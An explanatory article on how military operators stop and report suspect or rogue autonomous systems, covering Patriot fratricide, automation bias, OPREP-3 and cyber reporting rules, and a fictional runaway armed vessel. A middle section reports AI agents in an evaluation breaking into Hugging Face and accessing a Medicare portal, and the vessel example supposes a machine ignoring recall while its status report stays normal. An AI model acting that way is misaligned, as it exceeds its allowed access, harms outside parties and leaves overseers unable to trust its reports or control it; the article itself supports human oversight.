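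The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign and found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. It also found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic". That protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

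When friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very accurate system raises many false alarms. If Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. A crew that had never seen a false warning in training would have had no reason to expect one.

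The Army had some notice before the war that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the problem, but the findings never reached the crews' training. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. A general at Fort Bliss then asked the laboratory of Hawley, an Army psychologist, how Patriot units had come to place "absolute trust in automation".

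Hawley traced that trust to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. As engineers automated more of Patriot, they left operators to handle whatever the machine could not, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied.

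### Automation bias

Psychologists call this unwarranted reliance on a machine "automation bias". It leads people to stop monitoring the machine closely and to follow its recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues measured the second effect in two experiments with more than 500 people, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked to show whether it contained enemies. They then saw one image again without its mark, judged whether it was an enemy target and decided whether to fire a simulated drone missile. Next a robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their minds. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its responses were random.

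When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent for their first answers to about 50 per cent for their final answers, no better than chance.

The participants were not military operators, and they had seen each image for only half a second, so those unsure of what they remembered had some reason to accept a second opinion. Trained crews working with familiar equipment might resist bad advice better, although the Patriot crews' training had pushed them towards trusting the machine.

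Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so a five-second minimum would have made no difference. A longer pause would probably have saved the aircraft, because its flight path was about to change. To use even a minute well, the crew needed independent information to check the symbol against, such as the missing identification codes or the wider air picture.

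### When somebody else notices first

Even organisations that are not under fire can be slow to discover what their systems have done. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its own investigation that about 700 agents had taken part, so the delay cannot be attributed to a single stray program.

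The second case took much longer to surface. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, more than two months after the access.

Neither case involved a weapon, and neither shows how long a navy would take to spot a rogue vessel. But the Hugging Face case adds a warning sign that no console displays, a complaint from someone the system is affecting. If a fishing boat radios that an unmanned vessel is bearing down on it, the watch should take the call seriously even when the vessel's own status report looks normal, because that report may be the least reliable source available.

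### Terminate, isolate or watch

An operator who thinks a system may be compromised or rogue can terminate, isolate or watch it. Terminating means ending an attack, switching off the weapons or stopping the whole machine. Isolating means cutting its connections to other systems, so that it can't pass on bad data or receive instructions from an intruder. Watching means letting it run under close observation while specialists look for the cause.

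Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's controls to give trained operators "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating system functions. The department's principles for military AI, which the directive applies to weapons, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows "unintended behavior". Neither rule requires the operator to prove a cause before stopping the system.

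These rules cover design, however, while permission to stop a weapon comes from the unit's orders and rules of engagement. A sailor may have a working switch and still hesitate to use it without asking the captain. The captain can remove that doubt with standing orders that the watch should stop the weapon first and call the captain immediately afterwards.

Some weapons can't be stopped after launch. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the directive does not require an operator to be able to intervene throughout every attack. The paper gives the example of a small loitering weapon that searched an area for missile launchers. A data link could have let operators redirect it, but would have added cost and new weaknesses. The Pentagon never fielded the weapon because its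 leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high. If a unit launched a weapon without such a link and it went wrong, the operator could only warn people in its path and keep the remaining weapons on the ground.

Outsiders can't easily tell which weapons have a usable stop control. The Pentagon has said little about how the directive applies to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The revision that NSPM-11 ordered is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the Pentagon published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against any revision that shortened testing or made it harder for operators to exercise judgement over the use of force.

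The best choice depends mostly on what the system could do in the next few minutes. Watching makes sense for an unarmed survey drone over open water, because a fault poses little danger and the recorded behaviour may reveal the cause. Isolation suits software such as a tool that recommends targets. Planners can disconnect it, stop acting on its recommendations and keep its records for investigators.

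Isolation alone is a poor way to stop an autonomous weapon. One of the main military reasons for autonomy is that a weapon can continue its mission after losing contact with its operators, so cutting the connection could leave it armed, active and impossible to recall. The operator should switch off the weapons first and use an independent sensor to check that the machine has stopped attacking, because its status report may be false. The directive's reference to "system functions" allows for a partial stop, so a crew might disable a vessel's gun but leave its steering on to keep it from drifting into a shipping lane.

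### The price of being wrong

When a system is armed, waiting for certainty is usually a worse error than stopping it needlessly. If leaving a dangerous weapon running would do nine times as much harm as stopping a sound one, then stopping the weapon does less expected harm whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds one in ten. More generally, if *C* is the harm from stopping a sound system and *H* is the harm from leaving a dangerous one active, the operator should stop the system once the probability of danger exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*). Nobody will calculate this on watch, and both values are guesses, but an operator who waits to be 90 per cent sure is acting as though a needless stop were nine times as harmful as leaving a dangerous weapon running.

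Stopping a sound system during an attack can indeed do that much harm. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or coalition deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Shutting down every battery after the Tornado's loss would have protected friendly aircraft from Patriot but exposed troops to missiles that it was good at stopping. The directive accepts this trade-off. Under it, minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets".

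People who take over when the automation is turned off can also make mistakes. CNAS notes that automatic modes exist partly because a large raid can overwhelm human operators. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, while its commanders were dealing with several threats at once. CNAS attributes the mistake to cognitive overload and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. That is speculative but a reasonable warning against assuming that human control is always safer.

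A crew often doesn't have to shut down the whole defence. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode as well as an automatic one, as Hawley describes in an essay for CNAS (2017), and crews can quickly return it to human control. They can then hold fire on one doubtful track and continue to engage the others. If there is time, a commander can ask a neighbouring battery to cover the area before taking a suspect battery out of action. Holding fire is still risky, because the doubtful track may be a real missile heading for the crew.

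The officer with the unmanned vessel has an easier decision if nobody depends on the vessel for protection. Stopping it needlessly would mean a lost patrol and perhaps some embarrassment, but leaving it armed and moving could get people killed. If the vessel fails even once to turn back when ordered, and nobody can explain why, that is enough reason to disable its weapons and, if the crew can do so safely, stop it.

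## Making the report

After doing what they can to stop a suspect system, operators still have to tell a superior, usually without knowing what went wrong. The Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, forbids commanders from holding back a first report while they gather more information. It also forbids the service's watch staff from delaying one over grammar or punctuation.

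In a fictional case, a Marine lieutenant is supervising six armed unmanned vessels on a night patrol. At 02:14 she recalls all six, and five turn for home. Vessel Four holds its course at 20 knots towards another country's territorial waters, ten nautical miles ahead. It is still sending its position and status.

### From the console to headquarters

The lieutenant first calls her immediate superior or the watch officer by voice, because the person who answers can confirm that they understood. The Air Force rule sets no deadline for a call at this level. It makes the first installation or wing commander who learns of an event responsible for the formal report, and leaves those commanders to decide how they will be informed. Her unit's own orders therefore determine how quickly she must call.

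The commander's staff then makes the formal report in two parts. The first, which the Air Force calls "synchronous", is a phone call or chat message that the recipient acknowledges at once. The second, called "asynchronous", is a written message that headquarters staff read and distribute later. For reports that stay within the service, headquarters has five minutes to acknowledge either part. If it doesn't, the sender has to contact the next major command for help.

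Meanwhile, somebody else in the unit should call the cyber defenders and the safety staff. The formal report does not replace an accident report. To make sure the right people know, commanders must send the formal report even if the news is already travelling by another route, and they may not wait to find out whether another unit is reporting the same event. If two units report it, the service's watch centre picks one to continue.

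The lieutenant should make the call on a telephone that doesn't share the vessels' control link. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (CJCSM 6510.01B, 2012) requires staff to report over a different network from the one that may be compromised, since an intruder could be reading its traffic.

The next step is to preserve the records. The manual tells people who discover an incident to step away from the computer, touch nothing and leave it running in the same state until a specialist arrives. That advice suits an office workstation, but an armed vessel under way can't be left alone to protect evidence, so the lieutenant should stop what she can and write down each command she sends, with the time. She can still leave her console switched on and keep other people off it. The manual also warns that routine maintenance can delete old log files, which could destroy the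 record of the failure before anyone looks for it. Technicians must save a system's data before rebuilding it.

Follow-up reports contain only what is new since the first report. The Air Force uses a "corrected copy" to fix a mistake and an "upgrade" when new facts move the event into a more serious category. An upgrade is sent as a new first report and repeats everything known so far. If the unit can find out nothing more after seven days, it sends a final report, and the watch centre decides whether to close the matter or allow more time. For cyber incidents, units without other instructions must send a follow-up within eight hours of learning something new.

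### What the first report contains

The lieutenant can cover the essentials in under a minute.

| Point | Her report at 02:16 |
|---|---|
| What she saw, and when | Recalled all six vessels at 02:14. Five turned. Vessel Four did not, and a second recall at 02:15 had no effect. |
| Where it is going | Holding course at 20 knots. Should reach foreign territorial waters at about 02:44. |
| What it can still do | Engine running, gun loaded, still sending position and status. |
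| What she has stopped | Switched off the guns on the other five. Sent the same command to Vessel Four at 02:15. Its display shows "safe", but no other sensor has confirmed this. |
| What she does not know | The cause, whether another headquarters changed its tasking, and whether the other five have the same problem. |

Each entry except the last is something she did or saw on a screen. "Somebody has hacked Vessel Four" would be an inference, and a poor one at 02:16, when a software fault would look the same. She may have a useful opinion about the cause, and her superiors will probably ask for it, but she should label it as a guess.

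The label matters because several people will relay the report before it reaches anybody who can speak to another government. The lieutenant says she thinks it might be an intrusion. The watch officer passes on a suspected intrusion, and the third caller reports an intrusion as fact. The people at the top then hear the same guess from three headquarters and may mistake it for three independent assessments.

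Naming a cause too early can also send the report to the wrong people. If the watch officer hears "hacked", the safety staff may stand down and other units may keep sailing with the same software fault. A report of a "broken antenna" may mean that nobody looks for an intruder.

The official forms allow for some uncertainty. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Incident Response* (2023), Instruction 8530.03, lets a unit enter the method of attack as "unknown" in its first report and fill it in later. The Joint Chiefs' form has spaces for the intruder and the country of origin, but it warns that the apparent source of an attack may not be the true one. However, the Joint Chiefs' manual requires the unit to give an initial assessed category even for suspicious events still under review, so a guess gets into the record early. An honest unit would add a line explaining how little evidence supports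 that guess.

### OPREP-3 and its deadlines

The main US format for urgent reports is OPREP-3. A flagword in the heading shows how far up the report must go. "Pinnacle" marks an event of national-level interest. The report goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which informs the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of War. The Air Force uses "Beeline" for urgent events of interest to its own leaders, and the commander's critical information requirement category for less urgent events that they want to know about.

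| Air Force report | Voice or chat | Written message |
|---|---|---|
| Pinnacle NUCFLASH | 5 minutes from the incident | 1 hour from the incident |
| Pinnacle | 15 minutes from the incident | 1 hour from the incident |
| Beeline | 30 minutes from the incident | 1 hour after headquarters acknowledges the first report |
| Critical information requirement | 30 minutes from the incident | 4 hours after headquarters acknowledges the first report |

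The Department of the Air Force calls these times "goals", but prompt reporting is mandatory. Combatant commands can test how fast their units report with White Pinnacle, a drill that allows 20 minutes to send a simulated report up the same route.

The services don't all count reporting time from the incident itself. A Marine Corps order also allows 15 minutes for a Pinnacle voice report, but counts from when the unit becomes aware of the event. It allows 30 minutes for a voice report of a serious incident to Marine Corps headquarters. Counting from awareness is fairer to a unit that could not have known sooner, but it doesn't show how long after the incident the country's leaders remained uninformed, which matters more to them.

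An unnecessary report does little harm. If an Air Force unit reports an event by chat and later finds that it did not qualify, it only has to notify the headquarters concerned. NETC, the Navy's training command, has told its units to report any event that might qualify and, if unsure of the category, to choose the higher one. The same rule is sensible for an armed vessel, though a headquarters that receives too many false alarms will start to take reports less seriously.

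### The nuclear code words

Four code words identify events that involve nuclear weapons or could lead to their use. The current Air Force text defines only NUCFLASH and refers readers to a joint manual and a restricted list for other variants of Pinnacle. The meanings below for the other three code words are the long-established ones from US nuclear accident policy.

| Code word | Meaning |
|---|---|
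| NUCFLASH | An event that could create a risk of nuclear war, such as an unauthorised launch |
| Broken Arrow | A nuclear weapon accident that does not create a risk of war, such as a fire, a non-nuclear explosion or a release of radioactive material |
| Empty Quiver | The seizure, theft or loss of a nuclear weapon |
| Bent Spear | A significant incident with a nuclear weapon that falls short of an accident, such as damage or a serious breach of handling rules |

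NUCFLASH has the highest precedence of any OPREP-3 report. The Air Force's definition covers any "event, accident, or incident" that could create the risk of a nuclear war, so the event need not involve an American nuclear weapon. An out-of-control vessel with conventional weapons could meet the definition if it were heading for another nuclear power's submarine base. When an event fits more than one category, the unit must use the highest, so a commander who recognised the danger would have five minutes to report it instead of 15.

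### The cyber deadlines

Cyber reports follow their own chain, from the base or ship to the service's cyber defence provider and then to US Cyber Command. The 2012 manual sets separate time limits for first notifying the next level up, submitting a fuller report, and entering the incident in the central database.

| Category and impact | First notice | Fuller report | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
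| Intrusion, high impact | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Intrusion, moderate impact | 2 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Intrusion, low impact | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Denial of service, high or moderate impact | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Malicious software, high impact | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Investigating | 2 hours after the system's owner confirms it is looking into the event | As for the most severe possible explanation | 24 hours |
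| Explained anomaly | None | 24 hours | 72 hours |

Units today may work to different time limits. The 2023 instruction still relies on the manual for intelligence reporting, but it ties reporting frequency to a separate risk assessment method, and the manual lets Cyber Command change the limits. No newer public table has replaced this one.

If the cyber staff record Vessel Four as a high-impact intrusion, they must notify the next level of command within 15 minutes, but if they record it as "investigating" because they don't yet know the cause, they have at least two hours to give the first notice. Even then, the fuller report must follow the timetable for the worst plausible explanation. A unit that suspects an intruder in an armed system should keep to the 15-minute limit even if it records the incident as "investigating".

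Intrusions, denial-of-service attacks and malicious software must also be reported through OPREP-3 if they affect systems that the Pentagon ranks as vital or important to its missions. Those reports should reach commanders as well as network specialists. Responsibility for telling commanders was so unclear that GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the Pentagon assign someone to oversee both incident reporting and the notification of leaders. The Pentagon agreed, and GAO closed the recommendation after the 2023 instruction came out. The responsibility is now assigned in writing, but that doesn't prove that commanders get the calls.

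### Where a rogue system fits

Reports of a malfunction that causes damage go to the safety staff, and reports of a compromised system go to the cyber defenders, who have categories for an intruder with full control, an intruder with limited access, and hostile software. If a foreign state has seized an armed vessel in peacetime, the event may also qualify for a Pinnacle Front Burner report, the OPREP-3 report for an armed attack, harassment or other hostile action against US forces before a conflict.

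The manual has no category for a rogue system. The nearest, "non-compliance activity", covers authorised users who expose a system to risk, for instance by failing to install a security patch. It would apply if a technician had loaded unapproved software onto Vessel Four, but not if approved software had developed a goal of its own and kept operating. The manual also does not allow anyone to close an event under "investigating", so this one would end up as an "explained anomaly".

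OPREP-3 suits a rogue system better because it sorts events mainly by their importance to leaders rather than their cause. An armed vessel about to enter foreign waters is of national interest whether an intruder, a bad chip or a badly chosen objective is responsible. The weakness of OPREP-3 is its threshold for reporting. A brief lapse by Vessel Four in empty ocean might not interest anyone in Washington, even if the news would be useful to other units.

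Lower headquarters can close that gap, because the Air Force requires them to write their own reporting rules for events below the national and service thresholds. Those rules could cover harmless departures from orders, as a captain's standing orders can aboard a ship. Until such rules are common, the lieutenant's best course is to use every channel that might apply. Her unit can send an OPREP-3 report about the danger, open a cyber report as "investigating", and tell the safety staff.

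### Twenty minutes at one desk

The example first assumes that everyone above the lieutenant acts promptly. The watch officer at her company calls the battalion, the battalion judges the event to be a Pinnacle, and its staff call Washington. Under the Marine limits, the report is due at the National Military Command Center by 02:29 and at Marine Corps headquarters by 02:44, counting from 02:14, when the lieutenant became aware of the event. The deadline for the written message uses the Air Force's one-hour limit. All the other times are invented. The last column shows what happens if the watch officer spends 20 minutes trying to find the cause before calling the battalion.

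| Who hears | Published limit | Prompt relay | Relay with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company watch officer | None | 02:16 | 02:16 |
| Local cyber and safety staff, called directly | None | 02:18 | 02:18 |
| Battalion | None | 02:19 | 02:39 |
| Task force headquarters | None | 02:22 | 02:42 |
| National Military Command Center | 02:29 | 02:25 | 02:45 |
| Marine Corps headquarters | 02:44 | 02:30 | 02:50 |
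| Recipients of the written message | 03:14 | 03:05 | 03:25 |

With a prompt relay, the call reaches the command centre with four minutes to spare. The 20-minute delay makes that call 16 minutes late, the call to Marine Corps headquarters six minutes late and the written message 11 minutes late, even though nobody else has slowed down. The delay doesn't affect the cyber and safety staff, because the lieutenant's sergeant called them directly. If they had depended on the battalion for the news, they would have heard it 20 minutes later too.

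The delay's effect at sea is worse than the missed deadlines. In those 20 minutes, Vessel Four travels almost seven nautical miles at 20 knots, and it crosses into foreign waters at 02:44. A prompt relay gives officials in Washington 19 minutes before the crossing to warn the other government that the vessel is not acting on orders. If the relay is delayed, they learn of the problem one minute after the crossing, when the other government may already have asked why the vessel is there.

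Under the Air Force's way of counting, the battalion couldn't defend itself by arguing that it became aware only at 02:39, when the watch officer called, and so had until 02:54. The calls to Washington and to Marine Corps headquarters also don't reach the task force commander, who has operational control of the vessels and may have ships nearby. The unit's own orders should put a call to the commander near the top of the list.

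If the waters ahead contained a nuclear power's submarine base, the Air Force's limit for a NUCFLASH report would expire at 02:19, the minute the battalion first hears. Even the prompt relay would be six minutes late. A chain with three calls is too slow for a five-minute limit. The Air Force lets commanders delegate the authority to report. A unit on that kind of patrol would need a similar arrangement, with the watch officer authorised to call the command centre and inform the battalion at the same time.

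### Minot, 2007

These deadlines have no effect until somebody notices something to report. On the morning of 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota collected 12 cruise missiles from a bunker and loaded them onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were going to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for disposal and should have carried no nuclear warheads, but six did. The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next morning and sat on the tarmac for about nine hours. Nobody knew that the warheads were missing for about 36 hours, until a Barksdale crew discovered them that evening.

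According to the Washington Post, an officer on the bomber's crew checked only the six missiles under the right wing, which were the harmless ones, and then signed a manifest for 12 unarmed missiles. The manifest didn't show that he had only inferred the status of the other six, so anyone who read it later would have had no reason to doubt it.

The Air Force's investigation found that airmen at Minot had skipped or botched several checks, any of which could have caught the mistake, and that respect for the handling rules had eroded. The Air Force removed three colonels and a lieutenant colonel from their posts, including the commander of Minot's bomb wing, and withdrew 65 airmen's certification for nuclear duties. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff, after a separate inquiry into nuclear missile parts that the Air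 Force had mistakenly shipped to Taiwan.

The reporting chain worked fairly well after the discovery, which went to the National Military Command Center as a Bent Spear. Gates heard the next morning. That response may have been quick if measured from when the unit became aware. But the Air Force's present table measures from the incident, and by that standard the report was already more than a day late before anyone made a call.

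### F. E. Warren, 2010

Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for most of an hour with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the US land-based force. Unlike the airmen at Minot, the crews knew at once that something was wrong, but they could not tell whether it was a fault or an attack.

According to The Atlantic, which broke the story, commanders at the base warned the National Military Command Center and the country's two other missile bases before they knew the cause. Warning the other bases was as useful as warning the command center. If those bases had been losing contact too, an attack or a shared flaw would have become much more likely, and only comparing the bases could have revealed this quickly. President Obama was briefed on 26 October, three days later.

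The Air Force eventually traced the failure to a badly seated circuit card in a launch-control computer. It maintained that the missiles had remained secure and that it could still have launched them from an airborne command post. If a crew had guessed "cyber-attack" in its first report, it would have been wrong, and the guess could have alarmed people with the authority to act on it.

Under a separate operations order, nuclear units must now also report outages, faults and repairs in nuclear command and communications systems to a dedicated watch centre. A similar loss of contact could therefore require both a report to that centre and a Pinnacle report to the National Military Command Center.

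## When the chain of command is unclear, silent or compromised

In the example of the six unmanned vessels, the lieutenant had one superior, who answered her call and passed the news on over a network that nobody had broken into. Any of these conditions could fail. The table gives the usual response to each failure. No published US rule covers these failures for autonomous systems, so the entries are based on every officer's general duties, and a unit's own orders may require more.

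| Situation | She must | She may | She may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commanders claim the vessel, or both disclaim it | Tell each what the other has said | Take the safer step that she can reverse while they settle it | Follow the order she prefers and hide the other |
| Her superior does not answer | Take the report to the next level | Stop the systems under her own control | Use powers that belong to the absent superior |
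| Her superior orders silence or continued use | Obey, unless the order is clearly unlawful | Go to a higher commander, a legal adviser, an inspector general or Congress | Commit a crime because somebody ordered it |
| The network may be compromised | Report by another means | Check orders that arrive over it | Treat every unwelcome order as a forgery |

### Two commanders, or none

A task force commander might order the five remaining vessels to finish their patrol while the Marine Corps office that manages their software orders them back to port. Navy Regulations, which also bind Marines, contain a procedure for contradictory orders. The recipient tells the superior who gave the later order about the earlier one, obeys the later order if that superior insists, and then informs the first superior. This procedure leaves the choice to people with the authority to make it and prevents confusion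 about where the vessels are.

The procedure fits less well when one of the callers is not a superior. A software office has a say in how units maintain their equipment but normally has no authority over a mission under way, so its "order" may be strong advice that the task force commander can overrule. The lieutenant has to make sure the commander knows that the engineers want the vessels stopped, and why, but she doesn't have to decide whether the order is binding.

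The situation is worse if both headquarters disclaim the problem. The task force calls it a software fault and therefore a service matter, and the service replies that a vessel at sea belongs to the task force. Until one of them accepts Vessel Four, it stays on her console, and a court would probably still regard it as her responsibility. She should tell each that the other has refused and ask the first commander above both to decide.

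That commander can be many levels up. The operational and administrative chains formally meet only at the Secretary of Defense, but in practice a service component commander, such as the general who leads all the Marines assigned to a combatant command, answers to both and can usually settle the dispute. A unit's orders should name that officer before it deploys, because a lieutenant is unlikely to work out who it is in the middle of the night.

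### No answer

If the company watch officer doesn't pick up, the lieutenant calls the battalion. Skipping a level to deliver a report is not insubordination, because it takes no decision away from the person she skipped. She should note the time of each attempt and tell the company what she has done as soon as somebody answers. If her superior is dead or incapacitated, command passes to the next officer in line, who has the same authority to give her orders.

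If no one in the chain of command answers, she gains no extra authority. She can still do whatever her standing orders allow, such as switching off guns and stopping engines, and she can warn a fishing boat in the vessel's path. She can't take over a neighbouring unit's boats or call the other country's navy to explain on behalf of the United States.

Sinking Vessel Four is the hardest case. The US standing rules of engagement preserve a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so if the vessel turned its gun on the Marines, their commander could respond at once. Sinking it merely to keep it out of foreign waters is a different decision. Either sinking it or letting it go could do diplomatic harm, so somebody who can weigh those risks should decide. A task force can make much of that decision beforehand by writing down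 what the watch may do if nobody has answered after a set number of minutes.

### An order to keep quiet or carry on

Some orders to keep quiet are lawful and sensible. A battalion commander can forbid the lieutenant to discuss Vessel Four on an open radio. An order to log that all six vessels came home is unlawful, because it requires her to make a false official statement. A commander also can't cancel a duty imposed by a higher authority. If the vessel has rammed a fishing boat and the commander forbids any report, that order conflicts with the Pentagon's rules on accidents. The lieutenant should point this out, ask for the order in writing and, if the commander insists, go to the next commander up.

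Orders to carry on are harder to judge. The Manual for Courts-Martial presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at their own peril. The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual goes further and requires service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to commit law-of-war violations. Obeying an order is no defence if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that it was unlawful.

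Suppose the commander keeps the other five vessels on patrol because a convoy needs them, although nobody has explained what happened to the sixth. The order may be bad, but it is almost certainly lawful. The lieutenant can object but must then obey, since wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer carries up to five years' confinement in peacetime. Now suppose Vessel Four has already fired on two fishing boats, and the commander orders the lieutenant to send the others, armed and running the same software, into a crowded fishing ground. She would have to refuse, because no reasonable officer could expect those weapons to tell civilians from combatants.

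Most real orders will fall somewhere between these. She can ask for clarification or propose a safer way to do the same job, and she can also call a judge advocate, a military lawyer. Under Article 6 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a command's senior judge advocate may communicate directly with the counterpart at a higher headquarters, so her concern can still move up if the commander is blocking it. But that judge advocate works for the command, so if the lieutenant is worried about her own liability, she needs a defence lawyer.

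Refusing an order and reporting a system are separate acts, and each needs its own justification. She can obey the order to continue the patrol and still report that the software is suspect. If she refuses to send the vessels into the fishing ground, she still has to report the fault, because another officer may send them. The law protects her from reprisal for what she communicates, but it does not allow her to disobey a lawful order because she has complained about it.

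### Protection from reprisal

That law, section 1034 of title 10 of the US Code, forbids anyone to stop a service member from communicating lawfully with a member of Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints with some independence from the commanders involved. It also forbids reprisals, such as a bad evaluation, a punitive transfer or a retaliatory investigation.

The law also protects reports up the chain of command, even oral ones made as part of the job, but only if the member reasonably believes they show one of several listed wrongs. These include a violation of law or regulation, gross mismanagement, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A report that Vessel Four is heading straight for a fishing fleet qualifies, but a report that a drone strayed over empty desert and came back might not, unless somebody had broken a regulation.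 The drone report would have protection if it went to an inspector general, because the law protects any lawful report made to that office, whatever its subject. An officer with a minor but puzzling fault to report therefore has surer protection in telling an inspector general, who cannot fix it, than in telling the chain of command.

Inspectors general are also slow. GAO estimated in 2015 that the Pentagon's investigations of military reprisal complaints had recently averaged 526 days, against a requirement of 180. The lieutenant should go to an inspector general when her superiors have suppressed a report or punished her for making one, and never as a substitute for the first call. Anonymity may be harder to obtain now, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of the inspector general system in September 2025 and promised to end anonymous complaints. Section 1034 does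 not protect her if she leaks to a journalist.

### A network that may be compromised

After the lieutenant reports over a separate network, as the Joint Chiefs' manual requires, she faces the harder problem of deciding whether to believe the replies. If she reports Vessel Four and receives a text saying that headquarters knows and she should leave it alone, the text may be from an intruder or from a major who is telling the truth.

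She can check by calling the major on a number she already has, or by sending a Marine across the base to ask. A messenger is slow, but an intruder in the network can't alter what the messenger carries. If only an ordinary telephone is working, she can say that an urgent matter needs a secure call or a visit, without giving classified details. If she has to use the suspect network, she should say so in the report so that its readers know somebody else may be reading it.

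While she checks, she should keep the guns off, but she should not conclude that she no longer has to follow orders. Once a known superior confirms the instruction by another route, she should obey it as she would any other order.

Responsibility for the network may be as unclear as responsibility for the vessel. The May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would order a review of who does what in Pentagon cybersecurity. It lists five offices and commands, allows for others, and would require the Secretary to name a single official accountable for the security of the department's networks.

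### Compulsory or protected reporting

Punishing people who fail to report a problem can lead to more reports, but fear of being punished for the underlying mistake deters people from reporting it. Civil aviation has more experience with this problem than any armed force has with autonomous weapons.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had recently begun encouraging its pilots to report such events anonymously. The crew reported theirs, and United warned its other pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

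The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the agency could also fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 it had NASA, which had no such powers, collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

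That number shows that people will report when they feel safe. It doesn't measure how much safer the reports made flying, because aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved over the same decades. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

A 2001 Danish law required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents and made it an offence not to, but guaranteed them confidentiality and freedom from punishment for what they reported. Controllers' reports of aircraft passing too close together rose several-fold in the first year, probably because controllers were reporting more of these incidents rather than making more mistakes.

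The House draft similarly combines a duty to report with protection for those who do, although much of it is unfinished. The Secretary would have to "require prompt reporting" of AI incidents, but the department could not take adverse personnel or contract action, or otherwise retaliate, "on the basis of that report alone" against someone who reported in good faith. The law firm Wiley warned in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that this may protect contractors less than they hoped. The clause also covers only retaliation by the department, so by itself it would not prevent a software company from firing an engineer for reporting an incident.

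The word "alone" stops an operator who carelessly loaded the wrong software from gaining immunity by being the first to confess. But an operator who doesn't know whether reporting a problem will lead to punishment for the mistake that caused it may say nothing. The Danish approach is better for honest mistakes, and the armed forces could still court-martial people for sabotage, recklessness and lying.

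Anonymous reports are suitable for near misses, where a delay of a few days does little harm. When an armed vessel is still moving, a commander must be able to call the reporter back, so the report should be compulsory and include the reporter's name.

### New commands with a claim on the same drone

In a speech on 30 September 2026, summarised in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities" over drones and robots. Ryan (2026) writes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have its own manpower, budget and power to buy equipment, and would support the regional commands. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also create a component command.

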